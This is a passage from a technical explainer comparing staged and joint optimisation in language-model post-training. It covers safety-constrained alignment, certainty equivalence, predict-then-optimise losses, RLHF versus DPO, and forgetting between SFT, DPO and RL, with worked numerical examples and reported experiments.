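For any $\lambda$ of zero or more, $D(\lambda)$ is at least as high as the best value a safe policy can reach. At the right $\lambda$ the two are equal, so the developer has to find the lowest point of $D$. The formula contains an average over the reference model's answers only, so one can estimate it by sampling answers once and scoring them. The function is also convex, which means that moving steadily downhill leads to the lowest point. In the three-answer example, with $t$ for the tilt on answer two, the dual function is

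$$\beta\left[\log\frac{5 + 2t}{3} - \frac{8}{13}\log t\right]$$

It is lowest where $2t/(5 + 2t) = 8/13$, which gives $t = 4$, the tilt in the table.

Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the losses caused by errors in the reward and safety models. If the reward model's error is $\varepsilon_r$, the objective falls short by at most a constant times $\varepsilon_r$, and a similar bound holds for each safety requirement. They measure the errors on pairs of answers from the reference model, so mistakes on answers it rarely gives have little effect on the measurement.

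In their experiments, also on Alpaca-7B, they estimated $\lambda$ from 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The calculation predicted the safety of the trained models well, and those models nearly met their targets. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, CAN gave the best safety at any given level of helpfulness among the methods compared, which included Safe RLHF and DPO on a single objective. The estimate of $\lambda$ settled after about 600 prompts, but it was too high with fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, especially when the safety requirement was strict. An overestimate makes the model safer than required and less helpful.

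A second version of CAN works without reward and safety models. It first trains one model for helpfulness and one for safety, then scores an answer by how much more likely each model is to produce it than the reference model is. This version did slightly worse. Huang and colleagues attribute this mainly to imperfect training of the two models, which made their probabilities inaccurate measures of helpfulness and safety.

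CAN calculates $\lambda$ as if training could produce any probability distribution over answers, but real training can only adjust the parameters of a particular network. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, point out that the $\lambda$ that is best when any distribution is allowed may not give the best model that the network can represent. Their method, Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), alternates between training the model with the current $\lambda$ and updating $\lambda$. After each round of training, it measures the safety of the model's answers, then raises $\lambda$ if they are not safe enough or lowers it if they are safer than required.

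Zhang and colleagues measure the network's limits with a number $\nu$, the parametrisation gap. They assume that for every possible policy, the network can represent one whose probabilities and KL divergence from the reference model are both within $\nu$ of that policy's. The shortfalls in the objective and in safety are then at most proportional to $\sqrt{\nu}$ when $\nu$ is small, so a gap 100 times smaller makes the bound 10 times tighter. The same kind of bound holds for CAN, with somewhat better constants, so the theory gives no reason to expect CAID to do better.

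The evidence for repeating the calculation is experimental. Zhang and colleagues used CAN and CAID to train Alpaca-7B to seven safety targets, with the same number of passes over the data for each method. CAN tended to miss the lower targets and overshoot the higher ones, while CAID stayed closer to all of them and gave a better trade-off between helpfulness and safety. The helpfulness and safety scores come from the same reward and safety models used in training, so they can't reveal faults in those models.

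In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, CAID also generally met two requirements at once, for harmlessness and humour, across 14 combinations of targets. The helpfulness gain was 1.11 when both targets were 0.2 and disappeared when both were 1.0. Zhang and colleagues say that larger models and more complex requirements still need testing.

### Certainty equivalence in control

Control engineering has a much older result of this kind. Suppose a controller steers a system, such as a ship, whose state (its position and speed) can be measured only with noisy instruments. Engineers can design the controller as if it had access to the true state, and separately design the best estimator of that state. The controller then uses the estimate in place of the true state, which engineers call certainty equivalence. This loses nothing in linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where the system is linear, the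 cost is quadratic and the noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve).

A single step shows why. Let $x$ be the ship's distance from its course and $u$ the correction, and let the cost be $(x + u)^2 + \rho u^2$, where $\rho$ sets the cost of steering. If the controller knows $x$, the best correction is $-x/(1 + \rho)$. If it has only an estimate $\hat{x}$, equal to the average value of $x$ given the measurements, with remaining variance $V$, the expected cost is

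$$(\hat{x} + u)^2 + V + \rho u^2$$

The uncertainty adds $V$ to the cost whatever the controller does, so the best correction is $-\hat{x}/(1 + \rho)$, the same rule applied to the estimate. Poor instruments still raise the cost by $V/(1 + \rho)$ on average, an increase that comes from the constraint.

Over many steps, the argument holds only if the controller's actions also have no effect on how uncertain later estimates are. In a linear system with a known response to steering, the estimator can subtract the effect of each correction exactly. If the response is unknown, a controller may gain by making an otherwise unnecessary turn to learn how the ship behaves, which a controller designed for perfect information would never do. The rule can also fail when the cost is not quadratic. Near rocks, for example, the controller should keep a wider margin when the ship's position is less certain.

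The result also requires a single controller that retains all its measurements. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen described a problem with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, but with two controllers, the second of which lacks access to the first one's measurements. The first controller's action affects the information available to the second, and Witsenhausen found a nonlinear strategy that performs better than every linear one.

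### Shannon's source-channel theorem

Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication contains another separation. To send data over a noisy channel, an engineer can first compress the data as if the channel were perfect, then add redundancy to protect the compressed bits, ignoring what they mean. Compression can reduce the data to about $H$ bits per symbol, where $H$ is the data's entropy. The channel can reliably carry up to its capacity of $C$ bits per use. Shannon showed that, with one channel use per symbol, the separate design can make errors as rare as the engineer likes if $H$ is less than $C$. If $H$ is greater than $C$, no design can, including a joint one.

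The proof relies on encoding data in blocks whose length grows without limit. Longer blocks mean more delay and usually more computation, and at any finite length a joint design may do better. Suppose the data are random bits and the channel flips 11% of them, so its capacity is about half a bit per use. Sending each bit uncoded gets 11% of them wrong with no delay, and no system with the same number of channel uses can get fewer wrong. A separate design would compress the data to about half as many bits, accepting some errors, and then protect those bits so that nearly all arrive intact. Its error rate approaches 11% only as the blocks become very long.

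Even with blocks of unlimited length, separate stages can do worse than joint optimisation when several senders with related data share a channel. Compressing each sender's data separately can remove similarities between their signals that would have helped the receiver.

### Assumptions that real models break

The KL result needs the first stage to produce $\pi_r$ exactly. If the network cannot represent that policy, the first stage ends at the nearest one it can represent, and the safety stage measures distance from the wrong place. Suppose that in the three-answer example the network can represent only three policies:

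| Policy | Answer one | Answer two | Answer three | Safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | No |
| B | 4/13 | 8/13 | 1/13 | Yes |
| C | 5/26 | 8/13 | 5/26 | Yes |

Reward training produces A, the closest of the three to $\pi_r$. Joint training produces B, the safe policy closest to $\pi_r$. The safety stage produces C, because A and C both make answers one and three equally likely. The staging loss is about $0.09\beta$. Policy A no longer reflects that answer one is more helpful than answer three, and the safety data cannot supply this information.

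Finite data can have a similar effect even in a network that can represent every policy. The exact safety stage preserves the relative probabilities of equally safe answers, but DPO on a limited set of safety comparisons directly controls only the pairs in that set. Many models may fit those pairs equally well but treat other answers differently. Huang and colleagues therefore claim that their DPO step approximates the best policy only if the dataset is large enough and the network can represent all policies.

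Errors in estimated rewards are proxy errors. If the staged and joint procedures both optimise the same faulty scores perfectly, they still reach the same policy.

The theorem also depends on the form of the penalty. Wachi and colleagues' proof uses the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product, and they note that the proof does not carry over to other divergences researchers have tried in place of the KL penalty. Some developers omit the penalty entirely, as the Olmo 3 team did in RL, and the theorem then does not guarantee that a later safety stage will reach the joint optimum.

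Lost support, where answers that a later stage needs have disappeared, is the hardest of these failures to repair by reweighting. Under Huang and colleagues' general definition, the divergence is infinite if a policy gives any probability to an answer that has zero probability under its reference model. A developer can restore such an answer by training on demonstrations of it, but must then decide how likely to make it, because its earlier probability can't be recovered from the collapsed policy.

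## Learning a reward or a forecast first and deciding second

A delivery company that plans its routes usually trains a model to forecast travel times, then gives the forecasts to a program that finds the quickest routes. The first stage is optimised for accurate forecasts and the second for good decisions. RLHF has the same structure, in which the reward model corresponds to the forecasting model and the policy to the chosen routes. In the ship example, separating the stages did not make the result worse. Whether it does in other cases depends on what the first stage predicts and how the second stage uses the prediction.

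### Accurate forecasts and bad decisions

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads, and a model forecasts how many more minutes road A takes than road B. In light and moderate rain, A takes 2 minutes longer, but in heavy rain B floods and A is 19 minutes quicker. The model can fit only a straight line to the three cases.

| Rain | True difference | Most accurate line | Another line |
|---|---|---|---|
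| Light | 2 | 5.5 | 3 |
| Moderate | 2 | −5 | 1 |
| Heavy | −19 | −15.5 | −1 |

A driver who follows the line with the lowest squared error takes A in moderate rain and loses 2 minutes. The other line has more than four times the squared error, but a driver who follows it always takes the faster road. Most of its error is in heavy rain, where it underestimates A's advantage by 18 minutes but still predicts that A is faster.

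Optimisation can also make a rare error very harmful. Suppose a model rates 1,000 options perfectly, except for a worthless one that it overrates by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01 points, but if the error puts the worthless option first, a program that picks the highest-rated option will choose it every time.

### When the average is enough

Both examples involve imperfect models. *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) shows that staging can give a worse result even with unlimited data and a model that can represent anything. Let $y$ be the unknown quantities, $z$ the decision and $f(y, z)$ the cost. The usual first stage learns the average of $y$ given everything the forecaster observes. The second stage then minimises $f(\mathbb{E}[y], z)$, but the company wants to minimise $\mathbb{E}[f(y, z)]$.

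If $f$ is linear in $y$, these two quantities are equal for every decision, so the staging loss is zero. The loss can also be zero when $f$ is not linear, as with the ship's quadratic cost.

Multiplying two unknowns breaks linearity. For quantities $a$ and $b$,

$$\mathbb{E}[ab] = \mathbb{E}[a]\,\mathbb{E}[b] + \mathrm{Cov}(a, b)$$

where the covariance measures how the two vary together. A planner who multiplies separate forecasts of demand and travel time leaves out the covariance. Cameron and colleagues prove that staging is still optimal if the two are independent given what the forecaster observes. They also prove that for any nonlinear way of combining two forecasts, some problem exists in which staging causes a loss.

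As a small example of their construction, suppose a firm must buy one of two services and pays the hourly price times the hours it uses. On half of days, Service 1 costs 10 per hour and the firm needs no hours of it. On the other days, it is free and the firm needs 10 hours. Service 2 always costs 4 per hour, and the firm needs 4 hours of it every day.

| | Average price | Average hours | Product of averages | True average cost |
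|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| Service 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |

All four forecasts are correct, yet the staged procedure chooses service 2 and pays 16. Service 1 would have cost nothing, because its covariance of −25 cancels the product of its averages.

The general version replaces 10 with a large number $N$, and 4 with a number just below $N/2$. With $d$ such choices and a fixed cost of $C$, the staged procedure has a total cost of about $C + dN^2/4$, and the joint one has a cost of $C$. For a fixed $C$, the ratio grows as $dN^2$, without limit. With the table's numbers, ten choices and $C = 1$, the ratio is 161. It is so large partly because the best possible cost is small. If $C$ were 1,000, the staging loss would still be 160, but the ratio would be 1.16.

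The firm could avoid the loss without joint training by forecasting the cost of each service directly, instead of forecasting price and hours separately.

Cameron and colleagues tested the effect in a simulation with 20 customers and 20 possible sites for one depot. For half the sites, a hidden factor such as the weather affected both demand and travel time. A model trained for the final decision matched the best attainable result at every level of correlation. The staged method did equally well when demand and travel time were independent, but fell further behind as the positive correlation grew, because its estimates made the affected sites look better than they were and it tended to choose them. Negative correlation made those sites look worse than they were, but this usually caused no loss because the method still chose the right site.

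The simulation used artificial data because Cameron and colleagues found no public dataset with the raw inputs from a real application. They found published planning systems for buses, shared taxis and freight that multiply demand by cost or travel time without accounting for weather or season, but how much this worsens the systems' results is unknown.

### Training for the decision

In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, first circulated in 2017, Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas proposed training a forecaster on the quality of the decisions it leads to. For a decision with a linear objective, their loss is how much worse the result is when the decision is based on the forecast instead of the true values. In the road example, the most accurate line has a loss of 2 in moderate rain, while the other line's loss is always zero.

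This loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes only when the decision changes. A small adjustment to the model usually has no effect on it, so the gradient is usually zero and can't guide training. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore used a smoother, convex substitute. Other researchers make the optimisation step smooth enough to differentiate, so that training can calculate how the forecaster's parameters affect the loss from a decision. Cameron and colleagues did this for their depots, adding a quadratic term so that the chosen plan shifts gradually as the forecasts change.

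Such end-to-end training requires solving an optimisation problem at every training step. Cameron and colleagues therefore recommend the staged method, which needs less computation, wherever it gives equally good results.

End-to-end training can also fall short of the best decision if the forecaster cannot pass enough information to the optimiser. Suppose two events either both happen or both fail to happen, with equal probability, but the forecaster can report only a separate probability for each. The best action has a loss of 1 in both cases but would be disastrous if only one event happened. Any report that leaves both cases possible also implies some chance of that disaster, so the optimiser always avoids the best action. Training alone cannot correct this staging loss because it comes from the form of the forecast.

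### A reward model first and a policy second

For any given policy, the RLHF objective is linear in the rewards, because it weights each answer's reward by the answer's probability and subtracts a KL penalty that does not depend on the rewards. If the reward model gives the correct average reward for every answer, the policy stage needs no other information about the rewards, so learning the reward first gives a result no worse than joint optimisation.

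However, comparisons may not reveal the average reward. Suppose 40% of raters value answer A at 4 points more than answer B, and 60% value B at 2 points more than A. A is then better by 0.4 points on average. Under the usual model of comparisons, the first group prefers A 98% of the time and the second group 12% of the time, so A wins only 46% of all comparisons, and a reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks B higher. Like the planner who multiplies averages, it has learned the wrong statistic, because choice probabilities are a nonlinear function of rewards. DPO fits the same comparisons with the same loss and also favours B, so this is a proxy error rather than a staging loss.

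The policy stage can magnify errors in the reward model. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models the learned reward as a mixture of an answer's true quality and an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, one acceptable with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.6. The worse answer has an appealing style, so the reward model scores it 0.72 and the better answer 0.56. The average acceptability is 70% before RL. RL lowers it to 69% with a KL coefficient of 1 and to 63% with a coefficient of 0.1. Collecting new comparisons on the latest model, as Ouyang and colleagues described, can correct such errors because raters then judge the answers that the policy produces most often.

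### Reward models compared with DPO

DPO skips the reward model but reaches the same policy as RLHF if the networks can represent any reward and any policy, there is enough data, and optimisation is perfect. This is because both methods choose the reward differences that best fit the comparisons.

Training a reward model and then running RL can give a different result from DPO when the networks are limited. Suppose four answers are equally likely under the reference model, and A and C cite a source while B and D do not. Raters compare only A with B, and prefer A three times out of four. A reward model that can only score whether an answer cites a source will also favour C over D. With $\beta = 1$, RL then produces A and C with probability 3/8 each, and B and D with probability 1/8 each. DPO with a separate adjustable probability for each answer learns only that A should be three times as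 likely as B. If raters would also prefer C to D three times out of four, the separate reward model gives the better result. This advantage comes from the reward model's assumption that only citations matter, since RL adds no information about preferences.

That assumption can also be wrong. Suppose raters compare C with D as often as A with B, and prefer D three times out of four. The simple reward model cannot fit both results, so it gives every answer the same score and RL leaves the reference model unchanged. DPO can make A more likely than B and D more likely than C. In practice the policy network also generalises between answers, so the outcome depends on whether the reward model or the policy generalises better.

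DPO and RL may also produce different policies if the policy network cannot represent the ideal one, for the same reason that the most accurate line led to the wrong road. DPO chooses the policy whose implied rewards best predict the comparisons, while RL chooses the policy with the highest penalised reward according to the reward model. So although DPO has one stage fewer, it still trains for predictive accuracy and not directly for the value of the policy's answers. RL, however, depends on the reward model being right about answers that no rater compared.

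### Learning the reward and the policy together

Standard RLHF uses demonstrations only for SFT and comparisons only for the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, proposed learning one reward from both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), chooses the reward parameters $\theta$ to maximise

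$$w_1 L_1(\pi_\theta) + L_2(R_\theta)$$

where $R_\theta$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty. $L_1$ measures how well this policy predicts the demonstrations, and $L_2$ how well the reward predicts the comparisons. If $w_1 = 0$, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the problem separates into ordinary reward modelling followed by RL.

The algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current reward and then adjusting the reward to fit the comparisons better, score demonstrations higher and score the policy's current answers lower. Li and colleagues prove that this converges to a point where no small change to the reward improves the objective. A better solution may exist elsewhere, so the search gap need not be zero.

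They illustrate the advantage with two equally good answers. Each answer appears in 50 of 100 demonstrations, and answer one wins six of ten comparisons. After SFT the model gives each answer half the time. RL with $\beta = 1$ then multiplies the odds by 6/4, so answer one reaches 60%, the same share as in the comparisons alone. The joint method pools the demonstrations and comparisons, which gives answer one 56/110, or 51%.

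More data does not fix the problem. Suppose both datasets correctly show that people choose answer one three times as often as answer two. RLHF multiplies the two ratios and makes answer one nine times as likely, while the joint method keeps the ratio at three. Multiplying counts the same preference twice here, although it was correct for helpfulness and safety in stepwise alignment because those datasets measured different things. This argument assumes that demonstrators and raters both choose answers in proportion to the same exponentiated reward. If demonstrations reflect what people can write and comparisons reflect what they value, pooling the two is harder to justify. The loss is also distinct from forgetting between SFT and DPO, since it occurs even when the later stage preserves everything learned from the demonstrations.

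In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 comparisons. A separate public reward model scored the models' answers. "Direct AIHF" is a simpler single-stage method that adds a demonstration term to the DPO loss and has no reward model.

| Method | 5,000 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.463 | 0.474 |
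| RLHF | 0.710 | 0.896 |
| Direct AIHF | 0.752 | 0.798 |
| AIHF | 1.167 | 1.190 |

RLHF beat DPO at both sizes, and with 10,000 comparisons it also beat Direct AIHF. Combining the two datasets in one stage therefore does not by itself explain AIHF's lead, which was largest when AIHF also learned an explicit reward. AIHF again beat RLHF in simulated robot tasks, where the demonstrations were good but the comparisons involved only low- and medium-quality behaviour. It did so even though it started from a random policy and RLHF started from one trained on the demonstrations.

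The gains were smaller at 7 billion parameters. AIHF averaged 64.8% over six benchmarks, Direct AIHF 64.3% and DPO 63.2%. Li and colleagues could not run the usual RL algorithm on their hardware at this size, so they updated the policy with DPO on new answers ranked by their reward model. Their RLHF baseline was Zephyr-7B-beta, a public model that its developers had trained with DPO, so the larger experiment does not compare AIHF with standard RLHF. The jointly trained reward model scored 72.6% on a test of reward models, against 71.2% for one trained only on comparisons. Nearly all of that gain came from reasoning questions.

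### When the objective may change

Gans argues for keeping the first stage neutral. His main result concerns a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease. A developer who considers missed cases worse than false alarms can give missed cases more weight in training. Or the developer can train the model to give accurate probabilities and let the doctor choose the probability at which to treat. If an unnecessary treatment counts as a loss of 3 and a missed case as a loss of 2, the doctor should treat when the probability is at least $3/(3+2) = 0.6$.

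If learning is perfect, both approaches lead to the same decisions. In practice, limits on data, model size and training time make fine distinctions hard to learn, and weighting the errors can reduce how much training rewards learning them. Suppose neutral training separates patients into two equal groups with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. The doctor treats the second group, at an average cost of 0.75. If weighted training instead separates them less well, into groups at 0.45 and 0.55, the doctor treats nobody, at an average cost of 1. If each error later costs 1, the doctor can lower the threshold to 0.5, and the average cost is then 0.3 with the neutral model and 0.45 with the weighted one.

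Gans proves that neutral training is at least as good for every such decision problem, under several conditions:

- Training must behave like a trade-off between prediction loss and the cost of learning finer distinctions.
- Building in preferences must reduce the training benefit of those distinctions.
- It must be possible to rank the two resulting models by how informative they are, although in general each could be better at different distinctions.
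- The outcome must have two possible values, and the user must be able to apply the best decision rule at no cost.

An ordinary weighted loss can fail the condition on training benefit. Compared with the standard logarithmic loss, it meets the condition only if neither weight exceeds 1. If a developer multiplies the loss on missed cases by five and leaves the other weight at 1, Gans's formula implies that the incentive to learn increases. The larger weight raises the prediction loss relative to the cost of learning, much as weaker regularisation would.

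This result is compatible with that of Cameron and colleagues. For a single yes-or-no outcome, the expected payoff of each action is linear in the probability, so an accurate probability is enough to choose the best action. Gans also does not show that exact joint optimisation can do worse than optimising in stages. His alternative to neutral training minimises a weighted prediction loss, whereas end-to-end training minimises the loss from the actual decision.

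Users may also fail to act well on probabilities. Gans cites an experiment in which many radiologists overrode confident AI predictions with less accurate judgements of their own, even though they knew the predictions were well calibrated. When using a prediction takes effort, a less informative model can be better if the effort it saves is worth more than the information it loses. A developer may be able to keep the neutral model's information and still save users effort by presenting its output as a few risk categories or a recommendation.

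Gans treats RLHF separately because it changes which answers a model gives, not just how it estimates a probability. If the reward matches the true objective and the objective stays fixed, RLHF never makes the result worse than the base model. But separation can be better when objectives vary. Suppose a technical answer is worth 0.9 to experts and 0.3 to beginners, and a simple one is worth 0.4 to experts and 0.8 to beginners. A model heavily optimised for experts almost always gives the technical answer. If half the users are beginners, its answers are worth about 0.6 on average, while choosing the better answer for each user gives 0.85.

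Gans proves that choosing afterwards works better in such cases if the KL penalty in RLHF is weak enough and the base model can produce the best answer for each objective. The proof also assumes that the separated system can find that answer without extra computation, however rarely the base model would produce it. Gans acknowledges that building the preference into the model may work better when a developer can draw only a few samples per request.

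## Later stages that undo earlier ones

Forgetting, such as Olmo losing its chat gains during RL, counts as a loss from training in stages only if joint training could have done better. Two papers offer proofs that later stages undo earlier ones, but the result depends on the measure used to score the finished model.

### A gap that longer training does not close

Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, score a model by a weighted average of its losses on two datasets, one of preference pairs and one of demonstrations:

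$$f_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1 - \lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the preference data count. Lower values of $f_\lambda$ are better, so the staging loss is the final value of $f_\lambda$ minus its minimum.

Their theorem concerns DPO followed by SFT, as when someone fine-tunes a model that has already had preference training. For some data, if the two stages are equally long, the staging loss stays above a fixed positive number no matter how long they run.

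The proof uses a tiny softmax model with one adjustable number $\theta$ and two prompts, each with two possible answers. The preference data favour one answer to the first prompt, and the SFT data demonstrate one answer to the second. The model gives these answers the probabilities

$$P(\text{preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\theta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{demonstrated}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta/2}}$$

The probabilities of the preferred and demonstrated answers always add up to 1, so training can raise one only by lowering the other. With equal weights, the best compromise is $\theta = -5$, which gives the preferred answer a probability of 92% and the demonstrated answer 8%. The split is so uneven because the DPO loss measures improvement over a reference model that already strongly favours the preferred answer.

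Suppose each stage takes 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.2, starting from $\theta = 0$. DPO lowers $\theta$ to about −17.4, and SFT then raises it to about 7.3. The average of the two losses ends at 4.33, against a minimum of 2.58. Longer stages do not help, because neither loss has a minimum at any finite $\theta$. DPO always pushes $\theta$ down and SFT always pushes it up. Fernando and colleagues prove that after long enough stages $\theta$ ends at zero or above, where the staging loss is at least 0.25. Their proof uses equal weights, but the final $\theta$ keeps rising as the stages get longer, so the example works for any $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1.

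The theorem proves that such data exist, not that they are typical, and the example is extreme. No value of $\theta$ is better than another on both losses, so staging produces the wrong compromise here rather than a model that is worse on both. The rate of wanted answers, averaged over the two prompts, is 50% for every $\theta$, so staging would make no difference to a developer who cared only about that rate.

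The result also depends on the fixed length of the stages. On its way from −17.4 to 7.3, $\theta$ passes through −5, so a developer who watched both losses during SFT could stop there and lose almost nothing. The SFT stage also has no penalty for moving away from the DPO model. Wachi and colleagues' stepwise method has such a penalty in its second stage, which is why it avoids a loss in theory.

Fernando and colleagues argue that a KL penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two datasets differ. This objection is fair in practice, because DPO applies the penalty only to the prompts in the preference data, and the model's answers to other prompts can still drift. The exact result for KL-penalised training assumes that the penalty covers every prompt that matters to the first objective.

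Fernando and colleagues also looked for conflicts in the real datasets they used. Some preference prompts resembled SFT prompts but had very different answers, which might indicate a conflict. However, the prompts were alike mainly in sentence structure, and the researchers do not consider the evidence conclusive.

### Alternating between the objectives

The obvious alternative is to minimise $f_\lambda$ directly. This takes more memory and time, because each step has to process both kinds of data and compute two gradients. Fernando and colleagues propose two methods that need less memory and time. Both alternate between the two objectives throughout training, updating on one at a time.

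Their first method, ALRIGHT, chooses the objective at random. At each step the training program

1. draws a 1 with probability $\lambda$ and a 0 otherwise,
2. takes a DPO step on a preference pair if the draw is 1,
3. takes an SFT step on a demonstration if the draw is 0.

The average step is then exactly a step down the gradient of $f_\lambda$. Fernando and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, the expected gap to the minimum is at most a constant times $\log T/\sqrt{T}$. The gap therefore approaches zero, though slowly, since going from 10,000 steps to a million reduces this ratio only from 0.092 to 0.014. The proof requires both losses to be convex, which holds for a softmax model with fixed features but not for a language model whose inner layers are also trained, so a real run of ALRIGHT may still have a search gap.

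MAXRIGHT chooses whichever objective is further behind. The developer first trains on each objective separately to estimate its lowest attainable loss, $f^*_{\text{DPO}}$ or $f^*_{\text{SFT}}$. At each step the program then draws one example of each kind and compares

$$\lambda\,(f_{\text{DPO}} - f^*_{\text{DPO}}) \quad \text{with} \quad (1 - \lambda)\,(f_{\text{SFT}} - f^*_{\text{SFT}})$$

and updates the model on the objective with the larger value. Suppose the weights are equal, the DPO loss is 0.6 with a best value of 0.4, and the SFT loss is 1.3 with a best value of 1.2. The weighted shortfalls are 0.1 and 0.05, so the next step is a DPO step, even though the SFT loss is the larger number.

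To save memory, the program can compare both losses only every $k$ steps. Between comparisons, it uses stored values and updates only the one for the objective it is training. The main experiments used $k = 10$. With $k = 1{,}000$, the model swung back and forth between the objectives, much as in staged training. MAXRIGHT has no convergence theorem. It also optimises for a different compromise from ALRIGHT at the same $\lambda$, because it reduces the larger shortfall instead of the weighted sum.

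### The comparison on Llama 3

Fernando and colleagues tested these methods on Llama-3-8B, using 6,000 human preference pairs and 24,000 demonstrations written by GPT-4. They trained small matrices added to the model instead of all its parameters. "Mix" in the table minimises the weighted sum directly. The staged runs made four passes over the data in total, with three, two or one for SFT and the rest for DPO. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to a reference answer from the preference dataset. MMLU is a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

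| Method | Win rate, λ = 0.25 | Win rate, λ = 0.5 | Win rate, λ = 0.75 | MMLU, λ = 0.25 | MMLU, λ = 0.5 | MMLU, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| Mix | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| ALRIGHT | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MAXRIGHT | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 |

At equal weights, ALRIGHT's win rate was 20 points higher than staged training's, with almost the same MMLU score. Mix did about as well as ALRIGHT but took up to 58% longer than staged training, while the two alternating methods added little time.

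However, the staged runs in this table put SFT first and DPO second, the reverse of the order in the theorem, so their low win rates cannot come from SFT undoing DPO. DPO may instead have undone some of what the model learned from GPT-4's demonstrations, which would lower win rates if a GPT-4 judge scores answers in that style higher. MMLU might not show this loss, because it tests knowledge that comes largely from pretraining.

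The training procedure may also explain part of the difference. The joint runs could stop early once they reached a target based on both losses, but the staged runs could not. Every run used the same learning rate, so the experiments did not test whether smaller steps would help when DPO was the second stage. ALRIGHT also relies on a separate stage, because its DPO steps need a reference model, which Fernando and colleagues obtained in a separate SFT run.

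Experiments with Pythia-1B, a smaller model, tested the theorem's order of stages. When SFT came second, the staged models showed the forgetting that the theorem describes and ended up favouring the SFT objective, even after five passes of DPO and only one of SFT. When DPO came second, the staged models had a better DPO loss than the alternating ones but a worse SFT loss.

### Whether a higher SFT loss is a cost

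In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that RL after SFT always raises the SFT loss, that SFT after RL always lowers the reward, and that developers should therefore treat the two as one joint problem.

For the first order, they assume that SFT fits its data perfectly, so the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrations do. RL with a KL penalty then multiplies each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Writing $p$ for the distribution of the demonstrations, the SFT loss on a prompt rises by

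$$\log \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r/\beta}\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_p[r]$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if all the demonstrated answers to the prompt have the same reward. It equals the KL divergence of the RL policy from the demonstrations. The result is almost true by definition, because any departure from a perfect fit raises the loss, whether it makes the answers better or worse.

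Suppose 80% of the demonstrations for a mathematics problem are correct and 20% contain a mistake. After perfect SFT, the model is right 80% of the time and has an SFT loss of 0.50. If RL makes correct answers four times as likely relative to incorrect ones, the model is right 94% of the time and the loss rises to 0.62. The loss rises because the model reproduces the mistakes in its training data less often, which is a change developers want.

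A higher SFT loss can also reflect real damage. If 80% of the demonstrations cite a source and the reward model prefers answers without one, RL will make citations rarer. The SFT loss rises here too, so a developer cannot tell from the loss whether RL has removed errors or something valuable. Fernando and colleagues' mixed objective has the same weakness, because it penalises every increase in the SFT loss.

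For SFT after RL, Niu and colleagues assume that RL has found a policy from which any move within a certain range lowers the reward by at least an amount proportional to the KL divergence. They also assume that SFT moves the model by at least some minimum amount. Together, these assumptions directly imply that the reward drops, so they already contain most of the result.

These assumptions do not fit the RL method in the paper's own set-up. With a KL penalty, RL normally stops short of the highest reward. For example, if the reference model is right half the time and RL multiplies the odds of a correct answer by four, the RL model is right 80% of the time. SFT on correct demonstrations can then push accuracy above 80%. A weaker result in the paper, which assumes only that SFT makes a small change, limits how much SFT can raise the reward but does not rule out a rise.

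Niu and colleagues used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and a dataset of 10,657 sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. When RL began after SFT, the SFT loss on test data jumped and eventually rose above the original model's. They do not report accuracy for this order, so it is unclear whether the model's judgements of grammaticality got worse.

When RL came first, accuracy fell sharply once SFT began and ended at about 67.2%, below the original model's 69.5%. This drop matters more than a higher loss because accuracy measures the behaviour a developer wants. It is hard to attribute to conflicting objectives, since SFT and RL used the same correct labels. The SFT stage may have worked badly, and training a model with SFT alone could have shown whether it did. The experiment had no joint run for comparison, so it cannot establish that either order did worse than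 joint training.

### When a separate first stage helps

ORPO and ASFT combine SFT and preference training in a single stage, with one loss and no reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, found that both work better after a separate SFT stage.

Let $\pi(y)$ be the model's probability of an answer, adjusted for its length, and let the odds of the answer be $\pi(y)/(1 - \pi(y))$. With $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, ORPO minimises

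$$-\log \pi(y_w) - \lambda \log \sigma\big(\log \text{odds}(y_w) - \log \text{odds}(y_l)\big)$$

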